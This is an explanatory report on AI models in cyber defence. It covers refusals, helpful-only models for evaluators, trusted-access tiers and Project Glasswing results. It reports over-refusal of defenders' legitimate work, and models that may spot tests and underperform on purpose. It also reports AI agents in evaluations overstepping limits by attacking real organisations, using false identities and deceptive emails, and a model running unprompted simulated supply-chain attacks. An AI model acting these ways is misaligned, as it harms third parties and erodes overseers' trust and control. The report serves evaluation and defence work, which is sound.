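The order is only approximate. Storage under the customer's control keeps the provider's staff away from the evidence, but it leaves a 30-day archive that wouldn't exist under zero retention. During an intrusion, the attacker may already be inside the customer's cloud account and able to read any findings the team has pasted into the model. The team should therefore keep the archive in a separate account with separate credentials.

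Using a government cloud doesn't automatically loosen a model's safeguards either. Anthropic lists the main commercial clouds as platforms for its verification programme, but no separate government cloud. A government red team can apply, but approval on a commercial platform won't help if its evidence has to stay in a government region.

A closed model on site raises the same problem. Google supplies Gemini that way, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an on-site model among the ways to use its trusted-access programme. The third premise is strongest here. If the evidence can't leave the building and an ordinary closed model refuses the task, an open-weight model is the only option a defender can count on without negotiating a special arrangement. Hugging Face kept its stolen credentials in-house by using such a model in July 2026, though a defender who does the same has to pay for the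 hardware.

### A police unit, a hospital and a bank

Suppose a police forensic unit seizes a laptop from a suspected ransomware operator. The unit wants to analyse the malware, read the suspect's chats and check the names in them against criminal records. The malware contains no FBI data, so a vetted hosted model may be able to analyse it if the warrant and local rules allow. The criminal records should be processed in a cloud that meets the FBI's conditions. It is less clear where the chats can be sent, because the FBI's policy doesn't automatically cover what officers find on a suspect's computer, but a court may later ask who had access to that material.

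The unit should keep the whole disk offline if it might contain images of child abuse. OpenAI retains images flagged as possible abuse for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention, so an upload could leave the company with another copy of the evidence. With an offline model, the unit can also keep the exact version it used, so that a defence expert can repeat the analysis.

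When ransomware hits a hospital, the most sensitive evidence is usually data that models will handle. The hospital needs to know how the malware works, and safeguards may block that request, but it involves no patient records. Finding out whose records the gang copied does require reading patient data, though this work hardly resembles an attack. The hospital could send the malware to a vetted hosted model and the records to an ordinary model with zero retention under a HIPAA agreement. Anthropic's retention rule applies to Fable and Mythos, so an eligible hospital could use an older Claude model for the records without an exemption.

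Evidence is hard to split when attack code and patient data are mixed. A log may contain the attacker's commands alongside the patient files they returned, and someone has to remove the patients' details before sending it to the model that accepts attack code. Automatic redaction can miss a name in an odd format. A hospital without the necessary contracts on the day of the attack may have to work locally, even though the law would have allowed it to use a hosted model with those contracts in place.

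A bank that holds shared intelligence would usually choose storage it controls. Anthropic developed its system with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Storage controlled by the bank is probably enough for AMBER reports, if the sources agree that automated processing by a supplier doesn't count as sharing.

RED reports are harder to handle because they are restricted to particular people, not to the whole bank. If the monitoring software flagged a prompt quoting one, it would send an alert with details from the transcript to the bank's own reviewers. Reviewers who weren't part of the original exchange would not be allowed to read those details, even though the report had never left the bank's control. The bank could ask the source for permission, run an open-weight model that only the named recipients can use, or have one of those recipients read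 the report without a model.

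## Red-teamers and safety researchers who need models without refusals

Most defenders want a model that refuses less of their work, but people who measure what a model could do for an attacker need one that refuses nothing, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers give a few organisations access to such models, known as helpful-only models. Everyone else has to test the public product or use open-weight models.

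### What a refusal does to a score

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think tank's guide to testing AI models, explains that a dangerous-capability evaluation asks what a model could enable someone to accomplish. An ordinary account can't answer that question, because a refused task counts as a failed one:

*Measured score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks*

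Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 90 of the 100. If it solves the same share of the ten it attempts, it scores 6%. Its successor could solve 80 but refuses 95, so it scores 4%. The scores make the newer model look slightly less dangerous, but someone who stole it and removed its refusals would have a much stronger tool than the older model.

An evaluator could count only the attempted tasks, which gives the right answer of 60% for the first model. But with ten tasks the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 88%, compared with about 50% to 70% for all 100. The model also probably refuses the most dangerous tasks, so the ten it attempts are a poor sample. A model may even refuse every task, which leaves none to count. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues set it, so their test can't show how many it could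 have solved.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing scores both with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards can be hard to get, because developers may train a model to refuse while training its other abilities. No earlier version without refusals then exists, and they have to build one for the test. A badly made version could understate the danger, as happened with the uncensored Llama that could no longer use its tools properly.

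A developer can use the score without refusals to decide how carefully to guard the weights, and the score with refusals to judge what the public can get today. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared dangerous knowledge with refusals in several models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 knew a lot and refused reliably, so it looked safe to offer as a hosted model as long as nobody stole the weights. GPT-4o was also highly capable but answered readily, so it needed stronger safeguards. The comparison was a proof of concept on old models, but the reasoning still applies.

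### Who gets access, and on what terms

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access. Its examples include the model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies interpret this differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of nine developers, gives the terms for outside testing before recent releases:

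| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication of pre-release results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only | Two to three weeks | With OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Relevant filters off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release version; not stated whether helpful-only | Not stated | After Anthropic's review |

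Google's evaluators may still run into the problem with scores, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

The evaluators are a small group. OpenAI used the British and American government institutes, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), SecureBio for biology and the security company Irregular, among others. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had tested GPT-5 the year before. Access used to be even scarcer. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their 2023 release, then seems to have had no special access for some time.

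Evaluators mostly complain about having too little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't repair a failed test or design a new one, so they may miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. Besides the release date, developers have another reason to hurry, because a model can change a lot in 20 business days and the evaluators might end up testing a version that nobody releases.

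Payment and secrecy also affect how far the results can be trusted. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators and says that no payment depends on what they find. Some decline the money, and OpenAI lists METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. A non-disclosure agreement covers results from before a release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its own report on the model. METR did publish its own account, and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

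Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like after its release, but by then nobody can withdraw it, so pre-release testing arguably matters more for such models than for hosted ones.

Helpful-only access is also shallow. Charnock and colleagues class it as "black-box" access, since the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads answers. "Grey-box" access lets an evaluator, for example, retrain the model on other data or see the probability the model assigned to each word, and "white-box" access lets them inspect and change its internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, since a model that accepts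 every task can still fail one on purpose.

The next step may be evaluators who work inside the companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An existing agreement suggests what this could involve. After Claude broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR is investigating past events, but an embedded evaluator would ideally also test new models throughout their development, and would need a helpful-only version to do that well.

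### Tests with the classifiers off

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the clearest evidence that outside evaluators get access to models without refusals and learn things from it. The institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with American models, and the comparison depended on switching off the American models' filters. With the filters on, blocked tasks would have lowered the American models' scores, and Kimi K3 might have looked equally capable.

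In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems rely on) without being asked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests were entirely simulated and used a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These rates can help anyone deciding how much autonomy to give Astra judge what it might do if a safeguard fails, though they don't describe the product customers use.

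An earlier test by the AI Security Institute went wrong when agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In late July the institute ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and this happened in ten of the runs, or about 8%. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents set up false identities and sent deceptive emails, among other things. Scientific American reports that the person one agent targeted rejected its code and that the institute found no evidence of harm.

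The institute set out to measure the agents' abilities and also learned something about their behaviour. CSIS's guide treats ability and behaviour as separate risks, because a model can help a criminal by following instructions, while one that ignores instructions can be harmless. With every filter on, many of the runs would probably have ended at a block, and the institute would have learned little about what the agents do when nothing stops them.

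### Researchers without an agreement

To test whether a public model gives dangerous advice, a university researcher has to ask it dangerous questions, which the provider's terms may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes companies suspending accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspended researcher also can't use the account for other work. Some researchers therefore choose less offensive topics or tell only a few friends about a flaw they find.

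Longpre and colleagues made the first full proposal for a remedy. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Since attackers would also claim to be researchers, the proposal would let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts qualify. This would also reduce favouritism. Researchers had the strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Alternatively, companies could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process.

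Developers have only partly adopted this. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the original finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne, which runs schemes that pay people to report flaws, published a standard authorisation for good-faith AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the standard builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. It protects researchers only where a company adopts it, and no leading AI developer appears to have announced doing so. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress protect such research by law.

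The companies do offer bounties. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and between April and June 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got its model to answer all five of the company's biology questions. Participants have permission to attack the model, which is much of what the safe harbour was meant to provide. But both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and each scheme covers only the risks the company has chosen. Google's scheme is open to nearly anyone and lets researchers decide when to publish, though Google expects advance notice.

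Even a complete safe harbour would not give researchers a helpful-only model. They could test how well the safeguards hold without fear of losing their accounts, but they still couldn't measure what the model can do without them. Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders also can't easily tell whether a prompt filter, the model itself or the user interface blocked a response. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) adds that most developers disclose too little about changes to their models and filters, so someone who repeats a test later may unknowingly be testing a different system.

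### What open weights can replace

An open-weight model avoids these problems because nobody can suspend the researcher, the model stays the same for as long as he keeps the file, and he can change its internals. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) counts public weights as a form of deep access for safety researchers. By comparison, its entry for Anthropic lists only one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was given the same access as an employee.

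Two of the 2026 studies described earlier, David and Gervais's security tests and the betting test in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, depended on this freedom because they compared a model with its refusals removed to the original. An outsider could not have made that comparison with Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless the developer had supplied both versions.

It is doubtful how far the results apply to closed models. David and Gervais's findings for Gemma didn't even hold for Llama, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for Claude. Providers' filters also accounted for nearly all the refusals by closed models that Saebo and colleagues recorded. Open-weight models usually run without those filters, so a study of Llama doesn't cover such refusals.

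Testing methods carry over from one model to another better than measurements do. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) in which evaluators with access to a model's internal activity got more reliable results than they could from prompts alone. Existing open-weight models are good enough for developing such techniques, and the finding is a reason for developers to allow them on closed models too. But open-weight models can't replace a helpful-only version of the strongest closed model, because testing GLM-5.2 doesn't show how dangerous Mythos is.

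### The case against wider access

A helpful-only model is close to the ideal tool for an attacker, so developers especially want to protect it from theft. Stealing its weights may not be much worse than stealing the ordinary model's, because a thief could remove the ordinary model's refusals. With the helpful-only weights, the thief would avoid that work and its side effects. Stolen logins are a more likely danger. Criminals already use customers' stolen keys to access Claude, and a key to a helpful-only model would give them its full ability without a jailbreak.

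This risk grows with the number of evaluators. If each organisation has a 2% chance per year of losing a login, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten organisations loses one in a given year is about 18%. With 100 organisations it is about 87%. The developer can cancel a stolen login, which it can't do with stolen weights, but it first has to notice the theft, and that may be difficult. To protect evaluators' methods, companies should not store or analyse test traffic without permission under the EU code, and Google keeps no record of it. The developer may therefore watch the accounts with the fewest safeguards least closely.

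An evaluator could also misuse the access. Charnock and colleagues mention one who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, but they think developers can manage most of the risks of wider access with temporary accounts, strict limits on what each person can reach, and logs of who did what. The logs would have to record logins and activity without revealing the tests.

Honest evaluators can also cause harm by accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards, as were the Claude models that got into three organisations and the agents in the British institute's exercise. Anthropic says reduced safeguards are standard in cybersecurity evaluations. If the agents can reach systems outside the test, these evaluations become more dangerous as models become more capable.

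Missing safeguards were only part of the cause. According to Pinsent Masons, the British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute is tightening internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting, and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The institute did not conclude that it should test with the filters on. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

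These incidents are a better argument against giving helpful-only models to many people than against giving them to a few. A government institute and two of the best-funded AI companies all failed to contain their agents, and a small university laboratory would probably do worse. The laboratory could instead send its test to an institute, which would run it on the helpful-only model and return the scores. The researchers wouldn't need their own access to the model, but they couldn't investigate an odd answer themselves, and the institute would need enough time with the model to run other people's tests as well as its own.

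## How trusted-access programmes work and what they unlock

Few organisations will get a helpful-only model. OpenAI and Anthropic have built trusted-access programmes for the much larger number of security teams whose work triggers safeguards. The fourth premise of the case for open release is that these programmes still don't give defenders the access they need. Whether that is true depends on what approved applicants can do that they couldn't do before.

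### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex, TestingCatalog reports. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer safeguards on security work, while a few organisations got more permissive models. In April the company added tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

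OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, Anthropic was giving its strongest model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could automate over time.

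GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI showed what each level of access unlocked by publishing the answers to two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Either ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions, or a filter flagged the chat. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on and instructions.

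The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, broke into a test server and returned details of its operating system as proof.

The second prompt contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack that website. Through vetting, the provider learns who the user is, but it still mostly relies on the user's word that they have permission. A user who has shown a passport does have more to lose by lying than an anonymous one.

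In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak now has two tiers, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes:

- Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches.
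- Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model built on Sol, for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

Individuals and organisations can apply for either. OpenAI checks their identity, limits them to approved uses, monitors their activity and requires legal declarations about their work. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key. The announcement doesn't list the evidence OpenAI accepts or set target waiting times. A source told Axios in April that government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

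### Anthropic's route to three tiers

Anthropic began with a stronger model and far fewer users. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the unreleased Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Over 40 other organisations got access. They could search their own and open-source code, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that in June Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

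The first Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing. It was free and loosened the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet, but it did not include Mythos. According to Cycode, a security company that joined, members could do high-risk dual-use work, while prohibited uses stayed blocked for everyone.

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers. All three tiers include the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in which safeguards apply.

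| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting intrusions, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
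| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None set |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. Glasswing's members move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. A power company that only defends its own network doesn't need the Specialized tier, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access.

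Every tier still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last ban stops only attackers who reveal their purpose. The bans also affect a little legitimate work. For example, a retailer that wants to test whether its website would survive a denial-of-service attack will need another tool.

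Members also have to protect their logins from theft. At first, Defense Access required members to use a second login step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic bans long-lived keys and requires a login method that a fake website can't capture. The ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used one victim's key for about three weeks. Weekly replacement would have disabled that key within seven days, though an attacker who still had access to the victim's systems might have stolen the next one.

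### From application to changed answer

Suppose a supermarket chain has its own red team, and Claude refuses to write the exploits that the team needs. To get Red Team Access, the chain would go through these steps:

1. An administrator applies through Anthropic's online portal, using the account in which the team will work, and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number.
2. She declares that the company has the required security controls, which for this tier include background checks and company-controlled devices.
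3. She supplies proof of an established security programme. A current security certificate is enough, as is a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months.
4. She names the team and its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and sends evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.
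5. If the company qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest.
6. After approval, the administrator sets up a separate workspace (a section of the account with its own members and settings), adds the team, turns off API keys and switches the access on.

Claude keeps refusing until she takes the last step. Every administrator of the account also counts towards the 75-user limit, and if the total exceeds it, all the company's workspaces lose their access until someone removes the extra people. A company that adds a few colleagues during an emergency could therefore cut off access for its whole red team.

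A penetration-testing firm supplies different proof, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw. A small firm with neither can instead send several documents, including certificates for at least two testers and a report or client reference from the past year.

The firm then needs a second approval, because a tier covers only work on the member's own systems. If its staff use Claude and clients see only finished reports, it can apply to offer a "managed service", and Anthropic aims to review the application in about a week. The firm has to apply separately for each service it sells, and it can't yet sell a product in which clients prompt the model themselves.

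### What each tier changes

OpenAI measured the effect of its tiers with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The requests involved advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits, bypassing login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose persistent refusals had drawn complaints from security researchers.

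One published request was for a Mac program that would bypass the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypt the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. A thief can use such cookies to get into someone's accounts without a password, but a red team might want the program to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop.

Saebo and colleagues couldn't tell what closed models would have done without the providers' filters. OpenAI tested this for Sol on advanced requests, and removing the filters made little difference (1.5% versus 2.0%). Sol still refused nearly all the requests because of its training, so OpenAI had to train a separate model. A provider therefore can't always meet a defender's needs by switching off a filter for their account.

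Despite the 2.0%, Blue members can get exploits from Sol in some settings, though it refuses in others. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Sol under Daybreak Blue did best on its version of ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome, when each attempt had the standard limit of 300 turns. The benchmark may make it clear that the target is a test system, while the Keychain request gave no context.

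The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports, which are sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team with access to both might use Sol to search for flaws and write them up, and GPT-5.6-Cyber for the steps that Sol refuses.

Anthropic tested its tiers on whole operations. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of its ten challenges five times at each level of access:

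| Access | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The Red Team tier's 68% is practically the same, so its 16 failures probably reflect the limits of the model's ability. Fifty runs without a block are good evidence that blocks are rare in this tier, but they don't rule out a rate of up to about 6% per run.

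Defense Access covers investigating attacks, not carrying them out, so by Anthropic's rules the 46 blocks were correct and the four completed operations should also have been blocked. If every run had the same 8% chance of getting through, someone who misused Defense Access would have a 57% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but would also leave about nine blocked attempts on an account that Anthropic could trace to them.

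### Why these are not false-refusal rates

Neither test measures how often each tier would block a security team's ordinary work, which a team would want to know before applying. Measuring this false-refusal rate requires a sample of the legitimate requests defenders send, such as decoding a suspicious file, explaining an alert or checking that a patch works. OpenAI instead used requests that resemble advanced attacks, and Anthropic used complete operations.

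Two teams with the same access to the same model can have very different refusal rates, depending on the work they do. If Daybreak Blue refuses 98% of advanced attack requests, as in OpenAI's test, and 1% of everything else, a team that makes one advanced request in every 100 would have about 2% of its requests refused. A team that makes 60 in every 100, as a red team might, would have about 59% refused.

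Anthropic's figures also count blocked runs, and a single block stops a run. If a run had 20 steps, each with an independent 12% chance of being blocked, 92% of runs would be stopped. Someone who sends single questions would be blocked much less often than the headline figure suggests, even if every question were about an attack.

OpenAI's figure also doesn't count the opposite error, helping an attacker, so a model that helped anyone with anything would score 100%. The test shows that Daybreak Red is permissive, but not that OpenAI gives it to the right people. The test also measures whether the model completes a request, which is easier than giving an answer that works.

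The public evidence on how trusted access helps everyday defence is mostly testimony. SpecterOps, a security company that tried GPT-5.6-Cyber early, says the model finished vulnerability research in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. However, OpenAI published this account in its own announcement, and vulnerability research isn't typical of everyday defence. Anthropic warns members of every access tier that some permitted work may still be refused or blocked, but doesn't estimate how often.

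### What Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing provides the largest body of results from vetted access. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical.

All the figures are self-reported. The partners' total comes from 33 reports, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. The organisations sorted their findings in different ways, so a flaw that one company counts once might appear several times in another's total. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws a weaker closed model or an open-weight one would have found, although several partners said Mythos had saved them months or years of work.

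Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, because most partners aren't in the data. This is possible but optimistic. The project had roughly 200 members after June, about six times the number of reports, so the total would be five times greater only if members that didn't report found nearly as many flaws each as those that did. If they found half as many, the total would be about 3.5 times the reported figure. Organisations with impressive results may also have been more willing to share them.

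OpenAI's results are on a smaller scale. The company says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of a popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It also found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. In the first, the engine skipped a safety check when converting a value to a whole number, so a web page could produce an unexpectedly large number and use it to read or overwrite memory outside the intended area. The second let the attacker escape the barrier meant to contain such damage. Google has repaired the first flaw. When OpenAI published the list in August, it was still working with others to get the kernel, database and mobile flaws fixed.

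### How many flaws were fixed

Attackers can still use a flaw that has been found but not repaired. By early June, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that the project had disclosed to them, or about 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The share was low partly because maintainers need time to check a report and write a repair.

In October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that over 9,300 patches had been released so far, equal to roughly 7% of the approximately 134,500 flaws found. The true share of flaws patched is probably higher, because a single patch can repair several flaws and because fewer than half of the organisations said how many they had patched, often because repairs were still under way, as ETV Bharat reports. If the organisations that gave figures had found half of all the flaws,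 the share would be about 14%, and if they had found a quarter, about 28%. In either case, most of the known flaws had no reported fix.

A patch protects only the people who install it. In Anthropic's public record of its open-source reports, "patched upstream" means a patch has landed after the report. A hospital still running an old version of the software is as exposed as before, perhaps more so, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

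Some partners are patching faster. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Jeff Williams, who founded the group behind the OWASP list, told Infosecurity Magazine that most organisations still repair flaws at human speed, and that finding more flaws doesn't make software safer unless repairs keep up. Anthropic has also called checking, disclosing and patching the bottleneck. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

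This bottleneck limits how much defenders can gain from looser safeguards. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to patch known flaws, so a team with 3,900 flaws to repair doesn't need special access for most of that work. Special access is more useful for deciding which flaws to repair first. If the model can show that 50 of them give an attacker control of a server while the rest only crash a program, the team can start with those 50. Defense Access covers confirming flaws in this way, but if the proof has to be a working exploit, the team may need Red Team Access, which takes longer to get.

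## Whom trusted access leaves out

A trusted-access programme helps only the defenders it admits, and only while their access lasts. The fourth premise could therefore be true even if approved members got everything they asked for. Anthropic's exclusions are the easiest to examine because the company sets out in detail who may apply and for what, while OpenAI says less about what it requires for Daybreak.

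### People who work alone

Anthropic's programme admits independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (who earn money by reporting flaws to companies) as individuals, but only at the lowest tier, Defense Access. They need a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. This tier lets them confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic treats independent bounty work as internal use, so a bounty hunter doesn't need the second approval that a consultancy needs for client work.

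He can't get help developing exploits, which is available only at Red Team Access and above. This matters when the company that receives his report doubts the flaw is serious. If he has found two minor flaws that together give control of a server, the most convincing evidence is an exploit that uses both, and Claude may refuse to write it. He could apply for Daybreak Red instead, so Anthropic's rule doesn't exclude him from vetted access altogether.

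He could also set up a company. The firm could use a recent CVE credit in its own name as proof, and Anthropic lists no minimum number of staff for firms with such a credit. But he would have to declare that his firm runs background checks and uses only devices it controls, an odd requirement for a one-person firm.

A small firm without an accreditation or a CVE credit needs all of the following:

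- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

An established firm with five testers should meet the requirements easily. Two experienced testers who left a large consultancy in the spring to start their own firm can't meet them without first earning a CVE credit, however good they are. Submitting the right documents doesn't guarantee approval, but a rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

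### Seats, products and waiting times

Large firms run into the caps of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. A consultancy with 300 testers and five administrators, who also count toward the cap, could give Red Team Access to 70 testers, fewer than one in four, and only if its application had named them as part of the team. The rest would be limited to Defense Access.

The rules on products affect small organisations, which tend to buy security tools instead of building their own. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A program that checks email attachments and displays a verdict might qualify. An assistant that lets a school's only IT technician type questions about a suspicious login would not, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model. On some outside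 platforms built on Claude, the school could join the programme itself and link its account, but the technician would have to handle the application.

Such a school would do better to hire a security firm that Anthropic has approved to offer a managed service. One approved firm can serve many organisations that would never apply for access themselves.

Waiting times matter most during an intrusion. In early December 2026, Anthropic's target for reviewing applications was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team, but high demand was still pushing Red Team reviews past two weeks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active for about five days, so a victim who applied as soon as it discovered them might have got Defense Access before they finished. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait longer for Mythos, because their access starts about five business days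 after approval. A company that applied on a Monday and was approved on Wednesday would wait until about the following Wednesday.

The longer wait for Red Team Access does less damage, since companies usually plan penetration tests in advance. Any organisation can avoid the delay by applying before it needs access, but those with no security staff are the least likely to think of applying early.

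Defenders outside cybersecurity gain nothing from the programme because it loosens only the cyber safeguards. The biology filters still apply to its members, and a content moderator whose prompts trigger a different filter would still be blocked. Retention rules also exclude some teams that would otherwise qualify.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

Approval doesn't guarantee that access will last. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The company decides whether a violation has happened, and a red team's normal work looks a lot like one. The largest withdrawal so far came from the US government and had nothing to do with members' conduct.

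On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, effective immediately. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

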